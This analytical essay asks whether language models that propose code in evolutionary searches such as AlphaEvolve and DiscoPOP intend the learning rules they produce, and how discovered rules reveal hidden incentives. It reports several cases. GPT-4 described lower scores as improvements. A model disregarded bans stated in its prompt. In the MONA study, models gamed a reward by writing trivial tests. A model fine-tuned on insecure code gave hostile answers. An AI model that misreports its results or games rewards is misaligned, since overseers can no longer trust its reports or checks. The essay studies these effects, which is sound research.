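A language model often writes a reason next to the code it proposes, whereas gradient descent and random mutation have no reasons for what they produce. If that reason explains the code, there may have been a design intention from the start, though no person had it.

### How AlphaEvolve works

In AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search, Google's Gemini models do the mutating. Before the search starts, people mark the part of a program that the search may change and write an evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns one or more scores. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the loop that follows:

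1. A prompt sampler assembles a prompt, which usually contains the current program and some earlier ones that did well.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. A database stores the program with its score, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the programs that go into later prompts.

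The same company presented the forerunner, FunSearch, in 2023. It evolved single functions rather than whole codebases. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that FunSearch used a code-writing model to mutate programs and found rules for packing items into bins that beat the classical ones. It also constructed large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, but only 4 of 140 runs reached the headline result. Two systems from 2024 made more use of written reasons. EoH evolved a written idea alongside each program, and ReEvo had the model compare two programs and write down what would improve them.

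AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini into smaller ones, which made that routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure. But a faster multiplication doesn't change how Gemini learns from its data. AlphaEvolve came closer to designing a learning rule when it rewrote parts of a gradient-based search for matrix multiplication algorithms, including the optimizer, the loss and the starting weights. Those changes came from a series of 15 mutations, each an edit with its own prompt.

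### A loss function with a dip in it

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 search for a loss function for preference tuning. In preference tuning, a language model trains on pairs of answers, one of which a human rater preferred. The loss depends on how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer since training began:

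ρ = log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, and p₀ is that probability at the start of training, so ρ begins at 0. DPO, a standard hand-designed method, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), with β set to 0.05 in this search. This loss falls as ρ rises, so training always pushes the model towards the preferred answer.

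For each proposal, GPT-4 had to return a "thought", a name and some code. A program then trained a model of 7 billion parameters with the new loss and sent back its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. After about 100 proposals, the team picked a loss that also did consistently well on other tasks, and named it DiscoPOP:

loss = (1 − s) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s × exp(−βρ), with s = 1 / (1 + exp(−ρ))

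It mixes DPO's loss with an exponential one. On a separate test, the model trained with it beat GPT-4's answers 13.2% of the time, against 11.2% for DPO.

Unexpectedly, this loss doesn't always fall as the model moves towards the preferred answer. It rises from 0.786 at ρ = −2.37 to 0.847 at ρ = 0 and 0.878 at ρ = 1.44, so at the very start of training each pair pushes the model towards the *rejected* answer. Lu and colleagues suggested that the dip might catch noisy or wrongly labelled pairs. On a set of film reviews, 1.35% of the pairs lay in that stretch, and the two answers in those pairs were unusually close in quality.

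The dip seems to come from a mistake in the code. GPT-4 multiplied ρ by β inside both losses but not inside the mixing weight s, so s is twenty times as sensitive to ρ as the losses are. If s had also used βρ, the loss would fall everywhere. Five of the seven losses the team catalogued omitted β in a similar way, and the team recommended preventing this in future. GPT-4's two comments in the code describe a blend of two losses whose weights depend on the log ratio, and neither mentions a range where the loss rises. GPT-4 may therefore have intended the blend, but there is no sign that it intended the dip.

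The team also printed the log of a full run, in which some of GPT-4's reasons were factually wrong. After its first proposal scored 7.71, GPT-4 wrote that this had outperformed two older losses, although the prompt listed their scores as 7.88 and 7.84.

A later proposal gave older samples less weight, on the grounds that recent decisions matter more. But the code set the weights by position within a batch, and the model processes a whole batch at once, so no sample in it is older than another. Each chip handled two pairs at a time, with weights of 0.9 and 1. This loss scored 7.87, just below DPO's 7.89, but GPT-4 called the result a slight increase and concluded that emphasizing recent samples could help.

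It then suggested adapting the weights to each pair, and halved the weight of pairs where the model had moved towards the rejected answer, because these might be outliers or errors. The new loss scored 7.94 and later had the highest overall win rate against GPT-4's answers, 14.1%. It worked well even though GPT-4 had based it on a false lesson. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the search would have kept the loss regardless of how GPT-4 had arrived at it.

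### A game-playing algorithm and its comments

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, a family of algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. A CFR algorithm plays against itself many times. After each iteration, it computes every action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current policy. Actions with high accumulated regret become more likely, and the final strategy is an average of the policies along the way. The usual measure of quality is exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by switching to their best reply.

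The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the rules for accumulating regrets, turning them into a policy, and averaging the policies. The evaluator ran each candidate for 1,000 iterations on four small games that people had picked. Starting from a hand-designed variant, the search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR). It had the lowest exploitability of the algorithms the team compared on 15 of 18 games.

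The name refers to how the algorithm forgets. At iteration t, it multiplies each old regret by

d = tᵃ / (tᵃ + 1)

where a = 1.5 − 0.5v for positive regrets and a = −0.1 − 0.5v for negative ones. The volatility v is a running average of the size of recent regrets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At iteration 100 with v = 0, the algorithm keeps 99.9% of an old positive regret but only 39% of a negative one. With v = 1, it keeps 99% and 6%. It therefore forgets faster when regrets are large. Because the exponent for negative regrets is below zero, it also forgets those faster the longer it runs, which Li and colleagues describe as taking an existing human idea to an extreme.

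They then removed one feature at a time. The table converts their results into the factor by which exploitability typically rose.

| Feature removed | Games used in the search | Other games |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility tracking | 7 | 1.07 |
| Extra weight on new positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Separate discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
| Prediction of the next regrets | 11 million | 8 |
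| Leaving the first 500 policies out of the average | 180,000 | 100 |

Volatility-sensitive discounting, the feature that gave VAD-CFR its name, hardly matters on games outside the search. People overrated it too, since *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reproduces another version of the abstract that lists it first among the mechanisms behind the algorithm's success. The comments in the code describe at length how the algorithm should respond to volatility. Omitting the 500 early policies from the average matters most on new games, but the comments describe this delay without giving a reason for it. The researchers later justified it by saying that early policies are noisy and would spoil the average.

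Some of the comments also conflict. After iteration 500, the weight of each policy in the average is a product of several terms. According to one comment, the first of these terms gives less weight to iterations with large regrets because they are less stable. The next comment, marked "NEW", introduces a term that gives the same iterations more weight. For a regret of 1, these terms are 0.5 and about 1.22. A further term raises the exponent on the iteration number when regrets are large. For the same regret at iteration 1,000, it would multiply the weight by about 180, a much larger effect than that of the other two terms. Each term came with an explanation, but the code gives no reason for combining them this way.

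A second search, on an algorithm that builds up a population of strategies, produced a comment that it was crucial to evaluate the latest strategy rather than the average. When the team instead evaluated with the training procedure, which returns the average, exploitability on the games used in the search fell by about 40%. So a feature can come with a confident reason, survive the search and still make the score worse. These results come from one AlphaEvolve run per problem, and another run might turn out differently, as Oved and colleagues showed for similar systems.

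### Evolving a complete update rule

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, gave the model more freedom. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus rewrote entire reinforcement learning update rules, while the policy network and its optimizer stayed fixed. The evaluator trained agents with each candidate rule 25 times, using five random seeds on each of five tasks. A candidate joined its population if it scored at least as well as the current average.

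For each mutation, the model was told to rewrite exactly one major mechanism and to make changes "justified by the failure patterns" in the training record. It received losses, gradient sizes and error messages for this purpose. But selection used only a single score, so a poorly justified change could survive as easily as a well-justified one.

The best rules came from GPT-5.2. One of them, CG-FPD, trains a model of the environment, uses it to imagine many short sequences of actions, and scores each sequence. The policy then learns to match a target action. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the target is

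target = sum of wᵢ × (first action of plan i), with wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ/τ) / sum of exp(Sⱼ/τ)

where Sᵢ is the score of plan i and τ sets how strongly the best plans dominate. If two plans start with actions −1 and +1, have scores of 1 and 2, and τ = 1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 and the target is 0.46. If the scores are equal, the target is 0, an action that neither plan recommends.

CG-FPD has no value function, which is unusual, but the researchers had forbidden value-based methods. The opening prompt also ruled out algorithms based on cross-entropy methods or imitation learning, yet the planner refines its sequences with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples near the best candidates so far, and the policy learns by copying the planner. The prompts for later changes repeated the ban on value-based methods but did not mention the other two, which may be why the language model did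 not follow them.

On a simulated swimmer, CG-FPD's best policies scored 248, against 95 for PPO, the best hand-designed rule on that task. On a two-legged walker, they scored only 1,604, against 4,595 for SAC, another hand-designed rule. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their discoveries as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update.

### What a proposer would need in order to intend

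Anscombe's and Bratman's accounts suggest that, to have intended a rule, a language model would have to represent the end, choose the means because they serve that end, and be able to answer "why?" with the reason it acted on.

Representing the end is probably the easiest part. Random mutation has no access to the goal, whereas the prompt for VAD-CFR states that the aim is to converge faster on strategies that are hard to exploit. Zhang and colleagues similarly contrast blind mutation with language models, whose proposals depend on the task and earlier solutions. However, the end in the prompt can be narrower than the researchers' own. GPT-4 was told only that its score reflected "a downstream task", so it could aim at a higher score but not specifically at better conversation.

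A model with a goal in its prompt may not itself have that goal. One way to check is Bratman's test, which is to ask what happens when a plan fails. In the DiscoPOP log, GPT-4 tried label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too certain, fixed an error in its code, got a score of 6.43 and switched to another idea. That looks like pursuing an end, but the whole search was one conversation, with every earlier attempt in view. AlphaEvolve builds a fresh prompt each time and carries over a database of programs, so any intention the model has there may last no longer than a single edit.

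It is harder to show that the model chose the means *because* of the end. Lu and colleagues ran a smaller search for image-classification losses, with and without returning the scores to GPT-4. Without the scores, the results were worse and GPT-4 could not refine its ideas, so the scores influenced what it proposed. But including its stated reasons, or "thoughts", in the context made little difference in that smaller search, over three runs. The prompts for VAD-CFR asked for a rationale only half the time, and edits with and without one competed on the same terms.

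The model's stated reasons may still have influenced the code, since people also act for reasons they never write down. A more direct test would be to replace a stated reason with an opposite one, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the code changes to match. If the code stays the same, the stated reason did not produce it.

A language model can easily answer "why?", so its answer alone is little evidence of an intention. But a false answer doesn't rule out an intention. Someone who misreads the forecast and takes an umbrella still takes it to stay dry, and GPT-4's mistakes about earlier scores might be mistakes of the same kind.

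The code for the loss that was supposed to favor recent samples doesn't do what the stated reason describes. At best, GPT-4 intended to weight samples by age and failed. On Thomasson's account of artifacts, which requires a maker to largely succeed, the result would not count as an age-weighted loss. DiscoPOP's code does blend two losses as described, so the blend could be intentional, but the description doesn't mention the dip.

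### The evaluator cannot read the reasons

Deleting every comment from VAD-CFR would not change its score, because the evaluator selects programs by how they perform when run, regardless of what the language model wrote about them.

Suppose a cook adds saffron to a soup for its color, and blindfolded judges give the soup first prize for its taste. The color explains why the cook added the saffron, but not why the soup won. Similarly, a model's reason may explain why a candidate has some feature, but only the score explains why the feature remains after a hundred generations. If the dip in DiscoPOP helps with noisy labels, then the loss did well partly because of something missing from the model's stated reasons.

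Engineers who design by trial and error also keep what works, but they can re-examine a feature if they learn that the reason for it was mistaken. In these searches, the evaluator has no access to the reason, and that piece of code may never appear in the model's prompt again. EoH and ReEvo do better in this respect because they carry the written ideas into later proposals, but they too select programs by performance.

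The scores also show that a plausible reason is weak evidence that a loss will perform well. In the DiscoPOP log, the model gave a plausible reason for each of the first 14 working losses, but only one of those losses beat DPO. Someone who saw only the winning loss and its explanation would probably overestimate how useful the explanation had been.

### For and against crediting the model

The loss that gives less weight to possible errors is the strongest case for attributing an intention to GPT-4. In pursuit of a goal it had been given, GPT-4 stated a hypothesis and wrote code that roughly fitted it. If a junior researcher had handed in the same note and code, we would say they had designed the loss, even if the idea came from misreading an earlier result. Anyone who denies that GPT-4 designed it has to point to a relevant difference. That difference can't be full understanding, since people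 often don't fully understand their own rules either.

One possible difference is that the researcher's reason existed before the note, whereas a model might produce a fitting explanation for code it would have written anyway. The experiment with swapped reasons could settle whether that happens. A second difference is that a researcher who had added a term to favor volatile iterations would remember the existing term that does the opposite, or could at least be asked about it. VAD-CFR reads more as if several people had each made one change for a reason, without anyone being responsible for the whole algorithm.

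Another view is that the reasons belong to the people whose papers the model trained on. GPT-4's thoughts refer to margins from older classifiers, focal loss from object detection, and label smoothing. Its prompt also encouraged it to cite earlier literature. Peran and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how far such searches can go beyond recombining the training data.

This is probably right about where many of the reasons come from, but it doesn't settle who intended the result. Engineers also take most of their reasons from textbooks and colleagues, and they still act on them. The intention can't belong to the original authors either. The people who devised focal loss wanted better object detectors and had no plans for preference tuning, just as Silver had no plans for the Post-it note. Borrowing does explain how a reason can sound right where it doesn't apply. Favoring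 recent data makes sense for a system that learns from a stream of experience, but GPT-4 applied the idea to a batch in which nothing was recent.

On this evidence, the model can be credited with a design intention for single edits at most, and only where the code does what the stated reason describes. No model call can plausibly be said to have intended VAD-CFR as a whole. Li and colleagues, however, did design a shorter algorithm from it, by keeping the separate discounts, the prediction and the 500-iteration delay and removing nearly everything else. They chose these three features after measuring what happens without them, and they can explain why each is there. The shorter algorithm does about six times worse on the games used in the search, but its exploitability on other games is about a quarter lower.

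## Effects on the trained model that nobody intended

A learning rule also influences the trained model's behavior in ways the score may not show. Two rules can produce models with about the same score on the same task, while one of the models does something its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it. This can happen even when people wrote the whole rule, but an outer loop makes it more likely.

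### Hidden incentives

Suppose a news site trains a recommender to predict which articles its readers will click. The recommender can become more accurate by learning what readers like. It can also become more accurate if the readers change, for instance if people with unusual tastes stop visiting. The site's owners want only the first kind of improvement, but either one raises the recommender's score.

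In 2020, Krueger and colleagues used the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a system causes in its own future data. Some of these shifts are welcome. A good collision alarm prevents collisions it warned about, so those warnings prove false. The news site's owners would object to their recommender's shift because they meant it to predict readers without changing them.

In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed if a given learning rule, with enough capacity and training, would lead the model to pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. For example, every model has an incentive to memorize the answers to its final test, and researchers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

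A behaviour can still happen by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. Krueger and colleagues think this is often an advantage. For example, readers sometimes change their minds because of a good argument, and a recommender shouldn't have an incentive to prevent that.

The danger is that people may not know that the incentive exists or that their learning rule hides it, and a seemingly harmless change of rule can then reveal it. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised the problem at an earlier workshop, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, and the 2020 paper tested it on problems small enough to check by hand.

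### A game against one's past self

In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did in the round before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns ½ more than cooperating. But cooperating puts the agent in the lower row in the next round, where every reward is 1 higher. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0.

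If a point in the next round counts for γ points now, cooperating loses the agent ½ point and gains it γ, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above ½. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent learns from present reward alone and ought to defect. Changing its own future data can help the agent only later, so an agent trained this way has no incentive to do it, and the researchers therefore counted defection as the intended behaviour.

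Each agent was a single number that set its probability of defecting. It learned by REINFORCE, a standard hand-written rule that makes an action more likely when it earns reward. With this rule alone, agents almost never learned to cooperate.

The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop. Every T steps, it replaced the lowest-scoring fifth of the agents with copies of the highest-scoring fifth, ranked by reward on the last step. The reward table and the inner loop's γ of 0 stayed the same, but the agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large and T was small.

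An outer loop compares agents over a longer period than one round, which partly explains the cooperation. There must be another cause, because cooperation also appeared when T was 1. Selection on a single round's reward can still favour cooperators, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too and is now receiving the benefit. The following table continues an example from the paper's appendix, with five agents, no inner loop and selection after every round. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defection.

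| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: ½ | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | Agent 1 replaces agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects: −½ | Defects: ½ | Cooperate: 0 | Agent 2 replaces agent 1 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects: −½ | Defects: −½ | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −½ | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 1 (no change) |
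| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −½ | Cooperate: 0 | A cooperator replaces agent 2 |

Defection does well for one round, spreads to a second agent and then dies out. The procedure selects the behaviour that a far-sighted agent would choose, although none of its steps involves looking ahead.

The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced population-based training with REINFORCE as the outer loop. They used it to raise total reward over the last T steps, and agents cooperated as long as T was more than 1.

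A second test used prediction instead of reward. The learner had to guess two random numbers that both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But whenever its second guess was above 0.5, the first number in the next round was always 0. A guess of just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. If the first number has a variance of 1, that guess also lowers the next round's expected squared error by 1. Ordinary gradient descent kept the guesses near 0, while population-based training often pushed the second guess above 0.5.

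### Drift in a simulated news site

The same paper simulates a site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. Two quantities then change for that type of reader:

new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

new interest in that kind of article = old interest + 0.003

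The program then rescales the interests so that none can exceed 1. The chance that a given type visits next is proportional to the exponential of its loyalty. Ten equally loyal types each supply 10% of the visits. If one type has an interest of 1 in what it sees, its loyalty rises by 3 over 100 visits. It then supplies 69% of the visits if the other types' loyalties haven't changed.

The recommender was a small network trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 learners at a time and ran 20 trials, with and without population-based training, using the same random seeds for both. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the more accurate networks over the less accurate ones. It did not change the learning rate, so copying was the only difference between the two conditions.

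Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. Readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and those interests ended up further from where they began. The site typically had only one type of reader left after a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it shows them what they like, so the researchers compared drift at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive.

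This is a crude model of a news site, and the researchers built the drift into it. The experiment can show that an outer loop increases such drift, but not that real recommenders behave this way. The result also required a roughly even mix of readers at the start and reader loyalties that changed faster than their interests.

### Failures without an outer loop

Q-learning, another hand-written rule, sometimes failed the game test even without an outer loop. This version kept a running average of the reward from each action, chose the action with the higher average 95% of the time, and again counted only present reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating in 80–90% of rounds. In a larger set, it kept cooperating in 10 of 30 runs.

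The averages don't separate rounds by what the agent did in the previous round. When the agent mostly defects, most of its defections follow other defections and earn −½, and when it mostly cooperates, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0. Averages from different periods can therefore make cooperation look as good as defection, although defection would have earned more in any given round.

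But this happened only after the researchers gave the agent a false first memory of defecting and getting a bad result, and started every run as if it had just cooperated. Without that help, Q-learning always learned to defect. So a rule that counts only present reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but this experiment gives little reason to think the failure is common.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it, and gains nothing itself. In both small tests, swapping brought behaviour close to that of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation.

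Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift on the simulated news site. The copies of the site start with the same readers but soon differ, so the best recommendation on one copy may be poor on the next. Without population-based training, swapping mainly hampered learning. A remedy that works when there is only one number to learn may therefore fail on a slightly more realistic problem.

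### Ends and means

Krueger and colleagues conclude that "performance metrics are incomplete specifications". A metric specifies the goal, such as accurate prediction, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how a model reaches it. In principle people could extend the metric to score every possible strategy and side effect, but nobody can list them all. Scores learned from human feedback have the same problem, because a model can please human raters by changing what they like. A designer can manage incentives to discourage a whole class of strategies without describing any of them.

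The owners of the news site presumably want a recommender that predicts clicks well without changing the readers, but the score measures only how well it predicts. Ordinary training partly met the other requirement, because the learning rule corrects each prediction against the click that follows it and gives the network no credit for its effect on later readers. The owners may never have written that requirement down, or known that the learning rule was helping to meet it. If they then let an outer loop select the learning rule by accuracy, they lose that protection and put nothing in its place. Anyone who delegates the choice of learning rule therefore also delegates part of the specification, probably the part nobody wrote down.

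One could object that a rule specifies nothing unless someone chose it for that purpose. Owners who used gradient descent because everyone does had no intention about means to hand over, only a wish that the rule happened to satisfy. I think this is right about many real systems, but not about people who choose a short horizon specifically to exclude a strategy.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues made a recommender's score depend partly on how it changes users' preferences. They trained a model on past user behaviour to predict the changes a new recommender would cause. They then penalized changes that strayed too far from shifts they considered safe, such as those that would happen without the recommender. They tested the method only in simulation, and it requires someone to decide which changes are acceptable.

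*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the learning rule to constrain how a model earns reward. In one experiment, a Gemini model first writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes the program. It earns one reward for tests that are valid and correct, and another for the share of its own tests that the program passes. Neither reward measures whether the tests cover the problem, so the model can cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

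Suppose a model would earn a reward of 1 for correctness by writing either a thorough or a trivial set of tests, and its program would then pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step, writing the tests, with both its own reward and the later reward for passing them, so the thorough set is worth 1.6 and the trivial set 2. MONA credits that step only with its own reward, so both sets are worth 1 and the model has no incentive to prefer the trivial one.

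The team trained ten models with MONA and ten in the ordinary way, using the same rewards. The ordinarily trained models learned to write trivial tests. They earned more of the measured reward, but their programs did worse on separate high-quality tests. The starting point was unusual because the team had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it would have something to learn. MONA also can't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers. And it gives up good plans that human evaluators wouldn't recognize as good, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against a Go champion.

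Farquhar and colleagues give the first step no credit for later reward so that the model doesn't set up easy tests for itself. That is a reason in Anscombe's sense, so they intended something about the model's behaviour that is not part of the score. An outer loop that chose the horizon by measured reward would have given the first step that credit.

### Other ways a rule shapes the result

Horizons are only one way a learning rule affects a model. On the parabola used earlier, every workable rule ends at the same lowest point, and the choice of rule affects only how fast it gets there. The loss of a large network has many low points. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged optimizers too much by speed and too little by which of these points they reach. The optimizer helps determine which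 functions a network can learn, out of all those its architecture can represent.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on pictures of the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on, without ever returning to earlier pairs. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the final pair. With Shampoo, a hand-designed optimizer that takes account of how parameters affect each other's gradients, the network lost much, but not all, of its accuracy on the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate didn't remove the difference.

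People can also produce such an effect deliberately. Pascanu and colleagues propose multiplying each parameter's update by |θ|^β, where θ is the parameter's value and β is positive, to get a network with many parameters near zero, which people can then delete. If β = 1, a parameter at 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than one at 1 with the same gradient, so small parameters tend to stay small. Someone who used this method would accept slower training to get this kind of network.

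In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) found a difference of this kind in a language model. They rewarded the model for short answers, scoring each one only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red", so any three characters would get full marks.

With GRPO, a common hand-written reinforcement learning rule, the model sometimes produced a few nonsensical symbols. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model prevented this. Evolution strategies, which nudge all the parameters at random and move towards the nudges that do well, never led to nonsense and needed no penalty, though each setting had only four runs. The average rewards were close, at about 0.87 for the GRPO settings that went wrong and 0.89 and 0.92 for evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues suspect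 that evolution strategies favour solutions whose near neighbours also score well, and that a lucky string of symbols wouldn't have such neighbours, but they haven't confirmed it.

### A discovered rule among teammates

In Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the outer loop was still running while the agents learned. People usually freeze a discovered rule before using it, so any side effect then has to come from the rule itself. The experiments don't show whether a frozen rule would reveal the same incentives.

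Luo and Li studied how a frozen learning rule behaves in a setting its makers had not used in their search for it. In more than 1,800 runs, they trained agents whose teammates were also learning, and compared Disco103, the second DiscoRL rule, with MAPPO, a hand-written rule for teams.

A team's score can rise because either member has improved, or because the two have developed habits that work only for that pair. To separate these, Luo and Li saved both agents before and after training and tested all four combinations. In a navigation task, brief training with Disco103 raised the team's return by 1.07. But when the trained agent played with its teammate's untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The agent had not improved in a way that carried over to another partner.

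After about a million steps, the Disco103 teams had overtaken the MAPPO teams in return, 1.83 to 1.74, but they completed the task in only 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for the MAPPO teams. Completing the task required all the agents to be at their goals at the same time. Luo and Li attribute the lower completion rate to the Disco103 agents settling on compromises that kept distances short.

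In another task, agents flew in formation, where one can shelter the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied the source of the teammate's training data. In one condition the teammate learned from playing with the agent, and in the other it learned just as much in a separate simulation. Disco103 did far better in the first condition, by 0.70 at the end of training, while for MAPPO the difference was −0.04. The search that produced Disco103 contained no teammates, so nobody could have selected it for this dependence.

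Results from Overcooked, a game about cooking in a small kitchen, suggest the opposite. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their own teammates but averaged only 3.0 with ten unfamiliar partners, whom they collided with or blocked 28% of the time. Disco103's agents scored 2.8 with their own teammates and 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, with collisions or blocking 13% of the time. Luo and Li credit Disco103 with keeping behaviour flexible and describe MAPPO's agents as locked into rigid conventions.

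That reading is probably too favorable to Disco103. The reported changes imply that both kinds of agent scored about 13 with unfamiliar partners before any training, so both rules made their agents worse with such partners, though Disco103 did so by less. Since Disco103's own teams barely learned to cook, its agents may have stayed out of the way mainly because they had learned so little.

Luo and Li trace some of Disco103's behaviour to "partner-gradient blindness". Each change in an agent also changes what its teammate learns next, and Disco103 has no term for that effect. Standard hand-written rules such as MAPPO's usually lack one too, so this can't explain why Disco103 and MAPPO behave differently. The systems also differ in network size and in how they store experience. Luo and Li controlled for some of these differences and still found Disco103 unusually sensitive to its partners,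 but their comparison isolates the cause less well than MONA's, where only the horizon changed.

### Side effects of hand-written rules

GRPO's nonsense and MAPPO's collisions both came from rules that people wrote, and Muon is another such rule. People adopted it largely for its speed, and it is now a common default that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that Muon lacks gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions and learns all features at the same time. Pascanu and colleagues argue more generally that researchers' choices have already given existing systems biases, whether or not anyone is aware of them.

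Researchers have found that a language model trained to write insecure code may start giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, one model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o on the same insecure code with the learning rate cut to 0.03 times its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. A lower learning rate also changes the model less in the same number of steps, which fits their finding that stopping training early can prevent misalignment. In five of seven affected runs with open models, they could avoid it entirely by stopping after the model had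 learned at least 90% of the task. This did not work when they trained models on reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier.

Someone who tuned the learning rate only for coding performance would choose the default, because it does slightly better, and would also get the hostility. This person is in effect doing what an outer loop does, but more slowly. So the difference between hand-written and discovered rules is partly, but not entirely, one of degree.

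Exploiting an incentive raises the score by definition, so an outer loop with enough freedom will tend to favour rules that reveal incentives, including those the designers would have wanted hidden. The side effects of such a search are harder to notice because the higher score looks like progress. Muon's effect on features, by contrast, may have had nothing to do with why people adopted it. An outer loop also can't reject a rule for a reason that isn't in the score, as a person comparing rules can.

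It is also harder to find out what a discovered rule leaves hidden. In MONA the horizon is a setting that anyone can look up, whereas Disco103 has hundreds of thousands of parameters, none of them labelled as controlling whether later rewards are ignored. Even a readable rule may not reveal how the agent will behave if an outer loop is still running. In the game against one's past self, anyone who inspected the agent's own learning rule would have found a γ of 0 and expected the agent to defect.

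The last difference is how people can correct a side effect. Schreiber and Goldstein changed one number, while Luo and Li tried to adapt Disco103 to teammates by running its outer loop further with a learning partner present. When they tested the adapted rules in Overcooked, the better of two versions improved agents' scores with unfamiliar partners by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.38 for the original rule. Both improvements could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the adaptation helped.

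## Whether selection gives a rule a purpose of its own

A porcupine's spines are for keeping predators away, although nobody intended them to be. People talk about discovered rules in the same way, asking what an odd term in an evolved optimizer is for even when they know nobody put it there for a reason. Some philosophers think such questions have literal answers, because a history of selection is enough to give a thing a function.

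### Functions without a designer

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping blood and making a thumping noise are both results of having a heart, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so only pumping is the heart's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied this idea to natural selection in selected-effects theories. These theories imply that the selected function of a component in a search is whatever effect caused the search to keep or copy it.

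Survival alone doesn't give a component a function. Elliott Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest ones fall through holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Evolved programs likewise contain many components that survived without being selected for anything they do. The search that found Lion, for example, copied whole programs, so lines with no effect survived because of the lines around them and have no selected function.

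With other features, it is hard to tell which effect mattered. DiscoRL's unassigned predictions carry information about the policy's future entropy, but they may have survived because of other information in them, with the link to entropy as a by-product. Removing a component and measuring the damage gives better evidence, but it shows what the component contributes now, while the component's function depends on what it contributed during the search. For example, a feature that now makes one of AlphaEvolve's game-playing algorithms worse may have helped when it first appeared and stopped helping after later edits.

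It is also unclear which outer loops count as selection. Loops that mutate and copy rules clearly do. DiscoRL's meta-gradient has no competing rules and adjusts a single rule in the direction that would have raised the reward. Wright's conditions seem to cover this, since the weights have their values because of their effect on reward. Neander's version is about traits in populations and doesn't obviously cover it. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), counts learning as a form of selection alongside natural selection, which suggests a broad reading.

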